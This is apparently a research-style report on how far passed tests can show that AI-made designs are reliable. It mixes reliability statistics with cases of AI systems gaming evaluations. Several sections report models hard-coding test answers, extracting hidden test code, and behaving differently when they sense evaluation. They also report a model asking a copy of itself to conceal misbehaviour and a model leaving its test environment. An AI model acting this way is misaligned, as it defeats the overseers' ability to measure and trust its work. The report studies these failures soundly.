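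An AI designer could defeat an acceptance test by exploiting the score during design, by producing an artefact that recognizes tests, or by behaving differently itself when people evaluate it. There is plenty of evidence that AI systems exploit scores, and some evidence of artefacts fitted to their tests, mostly in software. There is also some evidence that AI systems notice when they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result.

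### Exploiting the score

Evolutionary searches were exploiting simulators long before language models existed, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects newer cases. Language models now do the same in engineering. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes an AI-guided search for solar-cell structures that score best in an optics simulator. The search proposed structures with tiers floating in mid-air, and others that exploited the way the simulator divides a continuous problem into discrete steps. With help from a coding agent, the researchers checked the results for violations of physics, changed the scoring or the simulator, and reran the search, repeating the process as new exploits appeared.

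METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The test is a clear example of how far exploits can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

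METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

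| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

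Other studies have found exploits to be much rarer. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tests AI models on long engineering tasks, at least some of them in software. Language models read all 2,912 trials by 14 AI models, and people checked each suspected exploit. They counted 38 attempts, or 1.3 per cent of trials. One model made attempts in 5.3 per cent of its trials, which would be 11 of the 38 if every model had the same number of trials.

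Tampering with the grading program never raised a score, because the benchmark graded with a clean copy that the models could not reach. Eight attempts to cheat in other ways did earn credit, and the researchers reset those scores to zero. But the count includes only exploits that the reviewers noticed, and a model that exploited an unknown error in a check might look like one that had done good work.

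*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with built-in opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function that affected the evaluation. The rate at which models took these shortcuts ranged from 0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had reinforcement learning after its initial training, took them much more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that training has a large effect on how often a system exploits its tests.

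Designers of engineering benchmarks now expect such attempts. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CLOSER-Bench*, propose this score for chips designed by AI agents:

R = G × exp(−Σ wⱼ ℓⱼ)

Here *G* is 1 if the chip passes every check that applies, including simulation, logical equivalence, timing and the factory's drawing rules, and 0 otherwise. For each target *j*, such as area or power, *ℓ*ⱼ is the logarithm of the ratio of the chip's value to the target, or 0 if the chip meets the target, and *w*ⱼ is a weight. With a weight of 0.5 on area, a chip that is 20 per cent too large but otherwise on target scores 0.91. A chip that computes the wrong answer scores 0, however small it is.

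The final evaluation also varies the operating conditions in ways the agent has not seen. It searches for signal paths with no timing limit, because an agent could otherwise meet a speed target by setting the timing tool to ignore the slow paths. Zhou and colleagues have run only a ten-task pilot, so these safeguards are still largely untried.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026) covers 47 tasks, including charging a battery quickly without damaging it. Agents can read the simulators but cannot change them, and programs outside their control calculate the scores. The paper says an agent therefore cannot raise its battery score without improving the charging physics. That claim is too strong, because protecting the simulator stops tampering but a design can still exploit the simulator's errors, as the floating solar tiers did.

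### Artefacts that recognize their tests

The simplest way for software to game a test is to recognize the test's inputs and return stored answers. A program that should sort any list could check whether the input is one of the five lists in the test file and, if so, return the stored result. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems in which agents could easily do this or edit the test file, and compares ways of detecting such behaviour. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases. Adding tests that the agent had not seen improved detection only slightly, possibly because a program that fails a hidden test may have cheated or may simply be wrong.

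The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work. The institute campaigns against developing superhuman AI, so it has a reason to stress such cases, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also lists fitting a program to the visible tests among the shortcuts open to coding agents.

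The nearest examples in hardware are circuit descriptions that fit their test programs better than their specifications. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) audited three benchmarks for AI-written circuits and found 26 problems where a benchmark defect affected the verdict. Where a test program contradicted the requirements, no design the researchers had proved correct could pass it. Other AI methods passed more of the defective problems, which is a bad sign because a correct circuit should fail them.

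Two of the systems in that comparison normally receive feedback from the official test program while they revise a design. In one setting, the researchers' own method also fitted its designs to the test program. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns of this risk and says that existing benchmarks for such agents generally cannot detect it. The paper recommends giving agents useful feedback while they work, but reserving random tests, independent reference models or equivalence checks for the final score.

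These programs and circuits are cruder than Volkswagen's software. A sorting program with stored answers fails on any new list, whereas the cars ran well on every road and failed only on emissions, which drivers could not notice. A comparable AI-made design would have to detect its test, work acceptably everywhere else, and fall short only in something that nobody measures in use. None of the studies above describes such a design. But an engine controller produced by a search program would be able to behave this way, and the invented scoring example shows how an ordinary objective function could reward it for doing so.

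### Designers that behave differently under evaluation

An AI system could also design carefully when it thinks people are evaluating it and less carefully at other times. Tan's statistical option assumes that future tasks resemble the sample, but if the system can tell qualification tasks from real work, the most important difference between them may be one that only the system has detected.

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Such actions became much rarer, but the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being evaluated. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

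METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR mainly tested what the model could do, so it did not measure how often knowing about a test changed the model's behaviour. METR had agreed to let OpenAI review and approve the post, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

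None of this evidence concerns a model holding back or altering an engineering design because it recognized a test. The Apollo result does show that a model's good behaviour can depend partly on whether it thinks it is being evaluated, and a designer using such a model would want to know how much.

### Are these only flaws of scoring and training?

Many developers would answer that these are faults in scoring and training, and that they find and correct them, as the solar-cell researchers did. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) argues that strengthening the checking program can address exploits of this kind, and proposes automating the work by having one AI agent attack a benchmark and another repair it. NIST advises developers to design training tasks carefully so that models do not settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The zero rate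 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark, and the small effect of exploits in *OWE-Bench*, suggest that such work can succeed.

In all the cases above, the systems were trying to pass their tests, which their training had rewarded. None of the cases involves an AI system hiding a fault in an engineering design that people then built. A hard-coded test answer is not evidence of sabotage, because sabotage requires an aim beyond passing, such as making a structure fail later.

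But a design can be dangerous without any such aim. Volkswagen's engineers wanted cars that passed emissions tests while using less fuel or urea, and the high emissions were a side effect.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks* and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) both cite research in which models that had learned minor exploits during training went on to misbehave in other ways. If that holds for the systems that engineers use, a flaw in a training score could affect work unrelated to the original task.

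Corrections can also make the remaining problems harder to see. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models explained their reasons in 72 per cent of exploits, according to MIRI, so people can catch many of them by reading the reasoning. Developers who penalize what they read there may teach a model to leave it out. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so overtly, partly because OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. Determining whether a model had improved or learned to hide its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide.

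## How much reliability a record of passed tests can show

Most designs cannot detect that they are being tested, and most testers are honest. Even so, a record of passed tests shows less reliability than people tend to assume. Simple statistics limits how much it can show, and that limit is far below what the most critical systems need.

### The bound from a clean record

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λT). A system that fails once every 1,000 hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing a 1,000-hour test.

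To rule out a failure rate, engineers need a test so long that a system with that rate would probably have failed. For 95 per cent confidence, they look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

After *T* hours without failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*T*. For a system that acts only on demand, *n* trials without failure show with the same confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below about 3/*n*.

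Modest claims are affordable. UK nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and about 30,000 clean trials are enough to support that figure. But civil aviation's best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which takes

T = 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years, and a single failure along the way would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

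In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would take over a million years of testing on average to see one failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. For a slow system that receives one input a day, the wait falls to 1.3 years if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time.

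Fixing faults as they appear does not help much either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. From the trend in these figures, they estimated that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program met the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

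### What a clean record implies about the future

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a system with a clean record is likely to keep working. They started by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then updated that belief using a clean test of *t*₀ hours. The chance of surviving a further *t* hours comes out as

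t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50 per cent. The chance of another 10,000 is 9 per cent, and of another million, 0.1 per cent. Under the same starting assumptions, the probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀, where *t*₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far, is 95 per cent, so the two calculations agree.

An engineer can start with a more favourable belief, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe about a system beforehand to conclude, after testing it for 1,000 hours, that it had an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, that person already put the chance at 46 per cent before the test.

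Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They point out that although computers could by then run far longer simulated tests, other doubts become more important as the number of tests grows. The test equipment may have faults, and so may the program that decides whether each answer is right. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in ten million for Sizewell B 20 years earlier.

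### The assumptions behind the bound

The 3/*T* rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, that each test adds independent evidence, and that the design does not change.

Tests resemble real use when conditions occur in them about as often as in service, so the developers of ACAS X based their simulated encounters on radar data. Search programs usually use narrower tests. Thompson tested his evolved circuit on two tones at one temperature, so its perfect score didn't show whether it would work on a hot day. If an AI system or its design can recognize tests and behaves differently outside them, even a carefully chosen sample fails to represent real use.

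Independence matters because repeating nearly the same test adds little evidence. Suppose 3,000 clean tests come in 30 groups of 100, and the tests in each group always pass or fail together. They then count as only 30 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. The same problem arises when a search scores candidates one after another on the same chip in the same room, or when an automated vehicle makes successive decisions about much the same scene. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts the statistics to tests that may be correlated.

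Any change to the design puts the old record in doubt. Littlewood and Strigini note that a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failure.

Using tests to choose a design, as a search program does, weakens the evidence more than changing the design does. A design that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests. If a search compares a million such designs, about 49,000 will pass every test, and the search will return one of them. The 95 per cent confidence applies only to a design fixed before the tests began.

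Engineers can restore the bound by freezing the search's final design and running tests on it that the search never used. This works for only one attempt, so somebody has to count the attempts. If an AI agent submits 20 different designs, each with a 1 per cent failure rate, and each faces 300 new tests, the chance that at least one design passes all of its tests is 63 per cent.

### Smooth behaviour and rare triggers

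Sampling works much better for many physical designs, because small changes in conditions cause small changes in behaviour. The search for NASA's ST5 antenna calculated the gain only every 5 degrees, which was reasonable because an antenna's size limits how sharply its gain can vary with direction. The narrowest ripple, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. ST5 transmitted at a wavelength of 3.5 centimetres, and the antenna had to fit in a space 15 centimetres across, so its ripples were at least about 13 degrees wide, too wide for a 5-degree grid to miss. The whole spacecraft was up to 15 wavelengths across and could cause ripples of about 4 degrees, so a test of the mounted antenna would need a finer grid.

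Engineers can test a beam at 1.5 times its expected load and draw conclusions about how it will behave under smaller loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software rarely allows this, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much measurable stress. A program that handles 1,000,000 correctly may fail on 999,999. Physical designs can also change behavior abruptly, as when a column buckles, but engineers usually know where to look for such changes.

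The multiplier that gives a wrong answer for just one 64-bit value is an extreme case. A trillion random tests have about a 1 in 18 million chance of hitting that value. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take 3 × 2⁶⁴ tests, or about 1,750 years at a billion tests a second.

The 3/*n* rule holds here. After a trillion clean tests, it puts the probability of failure below 3 in a trillion, and the true figure for random inputs is far lower. If ten random inputs arrived every second, the fault would appear about once in 58 billion years. But real inputs are not random. The value that triggers the fault might be a date or a sensor's error code, or somebody who knows about the fault might send it on purpose. In either case, the tests sampled the wrong inputs, and running a thousand times as many would hardly help.

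Faults that each rarely cause an error can also add up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about every five years, and removing any one would barely change that rate.

### What prior knowledge adds

Engineers usually know something about a design before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test record. However, the usual method needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people often choose a mathematically convenient set of probabilities, which adds unjustified assumptions. When the record has few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the result.

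Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, asks for much less. Engineers state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some demanding target ε. The method then considers every set of probabilities consistent with that statement and uses the least favourable one. If they want to claim a rate below *p*, and the system has run for *T* hours without failure, their confidence in the claim is at least

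θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

For example, let the claim be one failure in a billion hours and the target one in ten billion. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in the claim takes:

| Confidence before testing that the system meets the target | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 0.8 billion |
| 94% | 0.2 billion |

The table shows that prior knowledge reduces the testing needed, but not by enough to make the most demanding claims practical to test. An engineer who starts out 90 per cent confident still needs about 95,000 years of testing to reach 95 per cent. For less extreme targets, the reduction can make testing practical. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of automated vehicles to a feasible amount.

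The starting confidence needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, were free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding again, if nothing was known about it beforehand. After ten successes, that is 92 per cent. But the new project has to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. An unfamiliar design from a search program may have no comparable predecessors at all.

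Understanding the mechanism is another source of prior knowledge, because it can rule out whole classes of failure. Thompson and Layzell's analysis of their evolved circuit gave a reason to expect that its gates would not gradually drift, which no five-second test could do. In the table above, an explanation that raised an engineer's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent would reduce the testing needed by about 2.4 billion hours. It can also help engineers choose test conditions and judge whether behaviour between them is likely to be smooth. These benefits depend on the explanation being right, and turning it into a percentage is a matter of judgement.

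Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that using logs that leave out how a system failed can produce dangerously optimistic claims, even when the logs are used in ways that seem conservative. They considered a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a hazard, but some logs record only that it failed.

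### Tests written by AI

A second program can check the first, but this helps less if both fail on the same inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

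One reason separately written versions fail together more often than chance would predict is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each version fails on a tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If two versions fail independently of each other on the hard inputs, they fail together on one input in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent across all inputs.

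Language models have similar problems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the study Tan cites, compared models on three sets of tasks:

- 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 13 per cent.
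- 71 models answered 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. The figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent.
- 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and their errors compared with human ratings were again strongly correlated.

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A better model may therefore be a less independent checker than people expect. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, less accurate models scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

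*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Although three different companies built GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, the models' errors on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The exact figures are less certain because some of the models may have seen a few of the answers in training.

Neither study tested engineering work, but an invented example illustrates how shared errors could affect it. Suppose one model designs a circuit, another writes its tests, and each misreads one requirement in 20. If their errors are unrelated and there are three equally likely ways to misread a requirement, both make the same mistake on about one requirement in 1,200. If the second model misreads half the requirements that the first does, and chooses the same misreading 60 per cent of the time when both misread it, they make the same mistake on about one requirement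 in 67.

Engineers often judge a set of tests, such as those for flight software, by its coverage. Ghali, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms*, used AI agents to write plans for testing how data-centre equipment responds to faults. On two of Meta's platforms, coverage rose by 74 and 51 per cent compared with plans written by people, and reviewers accepted most of the new scenarios. These gains are useful, but neither coverage nor reviewers' acceptance measures how many real faults the new tests catch.

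Tests that exercise every part of a design can still miss a fault if they don't check for the wrong result it produces. For example, a test might switch a chip into its debugging mode and exercise all the relevant logic, but never check whether a secret key appears on the output.

A better measure is to plant known faults and count how many the tests catch. Xiao, Xu and colleagues planned to do this for AI-written test plans in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (September 2026). They planted four security faults in each of 31 small circuit designs, 124 in all, and used formal tools to confirm that each faulty circuit differed from the correct one. They defined a *coverage blind spot* as a planted fault that the tests miss even though they exercise at least 90 per cent of the lines of code and switch at least 80 per cent of the signals.

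Xiao and colleagues did not find out how common such blind spots are. They asked each of three models for five plans per circuit with each of four kinds of prompt, 1,860 attempts in total. The AI provider's format check accepted 1,857 responses, but only nine plans met the rules of the program meant to run them. That program enforced a rule about resetting the circuit that was missing from both the models' instructions and the format check. The researchers therefore reported no result on how well the AI-written plans worked.

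The reported baseline, a fixed template that used no AI, caught 36 of the 124 faults with 32 steps per test, 75 with 64 steps, and 78 (63 per cent) with 128. The last doubling of test length raised the total by only three, and more than a third of the faults remained undetected.

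## How the cases compare, and the dispute over checking AI designs

A hundred successful load tests on a beam are better evidence than a hundred successful runs of a program, and the nine cases differ just as widely in how strong the evidence from their tests was.

| Case | What chose the design | What people checked, and how | Rationale people could state | What the checks could not see | Does it sense and compute? |
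|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved antenna | Evolutionary search in a simulator | Gain and match, in simulation and a test chamber | The physics and the effect of symmetry, but not the bends | Angles outside the specification | No |
| Evolved circuit | Evolutionary search on one chip | Response to two tones, in five-second tests | Most of the mechanism, after long study | Other chips and temperatures | Yes, one signal |
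| Topology-optimized part | Gradient-based optimization | Stress and stiffness under listed loads, some rig tests | What each member carries, but not why there are five and not six | Loads nobody listed | No |
| Chip floorplan | Reinforcement learning on a proxy | Timing, power and drawing rules at sign-off | Why connected parts sit close together, little about exact positions | Leaks of secret data, unlisted patterns of activity | The chip does, but placement adds no logic |
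| Arithmetic circuit | Reinforcement learning or language models | Logic for every input, where engineers run a proof | What each gate does, but not why the layout won | Leaks, errors in the reference | It computes, but sees only its operands |
| ACAS X | Dynamic programming on a model people wrote | Millions of simulated encounters, flight tests, partial proofs | The model, costs and method, but no short reason for most entries | Pilots unlike the modelled ones | Yes |
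| Code from a qualified generator | People's diagrams and the tool's fixed rules | The tool, through traced requirements, reviews and tests | Nearly all, though not for a language model's weights | Mistakes in the diagram | Yes |
| Cryptographic constants | People, sometimes with undisclosed aims | Public criteria and known attacks | Nearly all for DES, 20 years late; no credible account for Dual_EC | A secret only the designer knows | No, but the program around them does |
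| Emissions software | Volkswagen's engineers | Exhaust on rollers, on a public schedule | All of it, but only inside the company | Emissions on the road | Yes |

The nine cases are well documented but are not a representative sample, so they are more useful for seeing where problems start than for estimating how often opaque designs fail. The two worst, Dual_EC and the emissions software, involved no search program and were not strictly opaque, because someone knew exactly why they were designed that way and hid it from the people checking them. Where a program chose the design, the problem usually came from a condition that nobody had written down, such as a sideways push or a different chip.

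Explanations were most useful when circumstances changed or when testers had to decide what to try next. They were of little use for the adders, because the acceptance criterion covered every input. The value of an explanation therefore depends on how much the acceptance criteria leave out, and it protects only people who receive it and can check it.

### A bracket and a pump controller

Suppose one AI system designs an aluminium bracket to hold up a pipe in a water plant, and the firmware (built-in software) for a pump controller in the same plant. The controller reads pressure, flow and temperature and sets the pump's speed. Both designs pass every test.

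Engineers analysed the bracket under the listed loads and pulled five specimens to 1.5 times the largest. While the metal stays elastic and bends only slightly, each component of the stress at any point in it is

σ = F₁s₁ + F₂s₂ + … + F₆s₆

where the *F*s are the three forces and three twisting moments that the pipe can apply, and each *s* is the stress that one unit of that load causes. Six analyses therefore predict the stress under every steady load the pipe could apply at that attachment, including loads nobody listed.

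The formula does not cover buckling, corrosion, fatigue, or a worker standing on the bracket. The most valuable extra evidence would be measurements of the real loads with the plant running, followed by a fatigue test. A rig that shakes the bracket 50 times a second applies ten million cycles in a little over two days. An engineer could also re-analyse the shape with independent software. None of these checks requires the AI system to explain why it chose the shape, and the bracket will not behave differently because it is being tested.

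The firmware ran for 3,000 hours on test benches, taking ten readings a second. If each of its three sensors can report 4,096 values, there are 2³⁶ possible combinations, or about 69 billion. The test took 108 million readings, so it covered at most 0.16 per cent of them. The firmware can also respond to sequences, and there are 2⁷² possible pairs of consecutive readings. No formula predicts its behaviour on untested inputs from its behaviour on tested ones.

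The test record supports a failure rate below about one in 1,000 hours, provided that the plant resembles the test benches and the firmware does not detect when it is running on them. Another 3,000 hours of testing would only halve that figure. Engineers would do better to read the source code, check which requirement each branch serves, and look for branches that no test reached. They could also remove inputs the firmware doesn't need. Without a calendar, a controller cannot change its behavior on a set date, although it can still count its own running time.

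### Is a system that only outputs designs safer?

In this example, the AI system hands over two files and people decide what to do with them, so it never acts on the plant directly. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for building AI this way in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organization now called MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument, which contrasts two programs. Both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A *tool* then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the alternatives it considered, while an *agent* carries out the action.

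Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could work the same way and would be "far more safe" as a tool than as an agent.

The search programs behind the antenna and the brackets fit his description well. None of them tried to mislead anyone, but some searches still produced misleading results because the calculation exploited errors in the simulator. Removing the power to act does not prevent this, and a summary can be honest even when the calculation it describes is flawed.

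Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why tools will lose out to agents. The first is economic. If a design project takes ten weeks, three of them for human review, even an infinitely fast AI designer makes the project only 3.3 times faster. Review then takes up the entire schedule, so a competitor who drops it wins. The second is that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. In engineering, a system that can order its own simulations and prototype tests will usually beat one that has to work from a fixed set of results.

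Gwern also expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool. An extremely dangerous answer might slip through, or the summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people. Google Maps itself is less passive than it looks, because thousands of drivers follow its suggestions and change the traffic.

Tools can also lead to agents without anyone planning it. A system administrator who read Karnofsky's essay described how automation usually proceeds: he writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act on the answer. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if a tool must find the best plan for its owner, and the tool is the owner's most capable resource, the best plan may be to put the tool in charge. For example, an AI system asked to design a water plant's control room could reasonably recommend installing itself.

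These arguments are mostly about what people will choose to build. They don't rule out that a tool would be safer for someone willing to pay for slow review, as aviation has done for decades.

A different objection applies even if people keep reviewing designs. A finished design can carry out its designer's choices without the designer present, as Volkswagen's engineers' choices took effect on every drive. The pump firmware makes ten decisions a second that no one will see. Installing it is the step that Karnofsky's tool leaves to people, and by taking that step they approve all of those decisions at once. Another reader of Karnofsky's essay similarly argued that people who follow a complicated plan without understanding it could bring about something they never intended.

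Restricting an AI system to producing designs still has an advantage, because a design file does not change while people examine it. They can study it for months, run it in isolation and show it to a rival expert, whereas an agent already working in the plant could react to the inspection. Almost all of this advantage remains after the bracket is installed, but how much remains with the firmware depends on whether the inspection finds everything that matters.

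Checking designs before they are used also depends on the AI system staying a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that supports a book on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A design system that can do this may affect the world before anyone has approved a design.

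### Is checking easier than designing?

Karnofsky's proposal works only if people can judge what the tool gives them. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that people cannot judge the outputs of a sufficiently powerful system, because the effects of those outputs would depend on a world that people only partly understand. If people could foresee all the effects of a system's plan, he writes, the system would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that people could not check any output powerful enough to "safely save the world".

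He gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century who was shown the design wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied the same year that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that, in his experience of research and development, verifying a solution is much easier than generating one in almost every field.

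Some problems are plainly easier to check than to solve, as Christiano says. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of Sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check. His other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write, although anybody can quickly see whether it works. A visitor can see whether posting a photo works, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

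For some problems, checking a solution is harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. A customer can get around this by accepting only programs that obviously stop. NVIDIA similarly limited its adder search to layouts that were guaranteed to add correctly. But a customer who does this also rejects good designs whose correctness is hard to see, and an unfamiliar AI design may well be one of those.

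John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that people know what to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he researched any object in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed that would have been worth the price of fixing. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, although he thinks there is a significant chance that delegation succeeds.

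His best-known example is also an air conditioner. *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* describes a portable model with 4.7 stars out of five on Amazon. It blows hot air out of the window through a single hose. Because that air comes from the room, warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. According to *Preregistration*, the official efficiency rating puts 80 per cent of its weight on tests in which it is only 3 °F (1.6 °C) warmer outside than in. One estimate cited there puts the efficiency of single-hose models at roughly zero when the difference is 15 °F, which is when people most want one. The rating does measure efficiency, but mostly in conditions where the flaw matters least.

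The nine cases support both sides, depending on what people were trying to check:

- **Whether an adder adds correctly.** Proving that a finished adder is correct is usually far easier than searching for a better one, so Christiano is right here.
- **Whether a floorplan is sound or better than the alternatives.** Sign-off can establish that it is sound. Researchers have argued for years over whether Google's method is better, which is closer to Wentworth's experience as a shopper.
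- **Whether a constant hides a secret.** Creating a trapdoor in Dual_EC took little more than one multiplication, while proving that nobody held the secret was impossible.
- **Whether cars are clean.** Portable instruments on three cars were enough to raise the alarm, which is tiny compared with the work of designing the engines. But the cars had been on sale for years.

Yudkowsky's air conditioner fits this pattern too. A thirteenth-century visitor could not explain the machine but could feel the cold air, measure how long it lasted, and refuse to pay if it stopped. Hidden properties are the harder problem. Around 1930, engineers welcomed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they did not burn or poison people. Chemists did not warn until 1974 that these compounds could destroy the ozone layer, a risk that no safety test had covered.

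The useful question about a design is whether people can state everything they need from it in a form that somebody can check. They nearly can for an adder, but they could not for a refrigerant, and that caused harm even though the designer was not deceptive.

### Using AI to find the flaws

Checking is also easier when someone points to the possible flaw, as the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He concedes that people would struggle to evaluate a whole codebase written by a language model, since they already miss many bugs in human code. But if another model points out a possible bug, judging that one claim is much easier than finding the bug.

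A careful reader who covers 200 lines an hour would need 50 hours to read a pump's 10,000 lines of firmware. If a second AI model flagged 40 suspicious places and each took 15 minutes to judge, a person would need ten hours to check them. But the people in charge can ignore a valid warning, as NIST did with Dual_EC.

Having a second model check the design saves nothing if that model misses an important flaw, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues report seeing AI generate both the design and its tests, although the long-standing practice is to keep the two separate. They also doubt that engineers can judge a design decision made by an AI system if they have never struggled with such a decision themselves.

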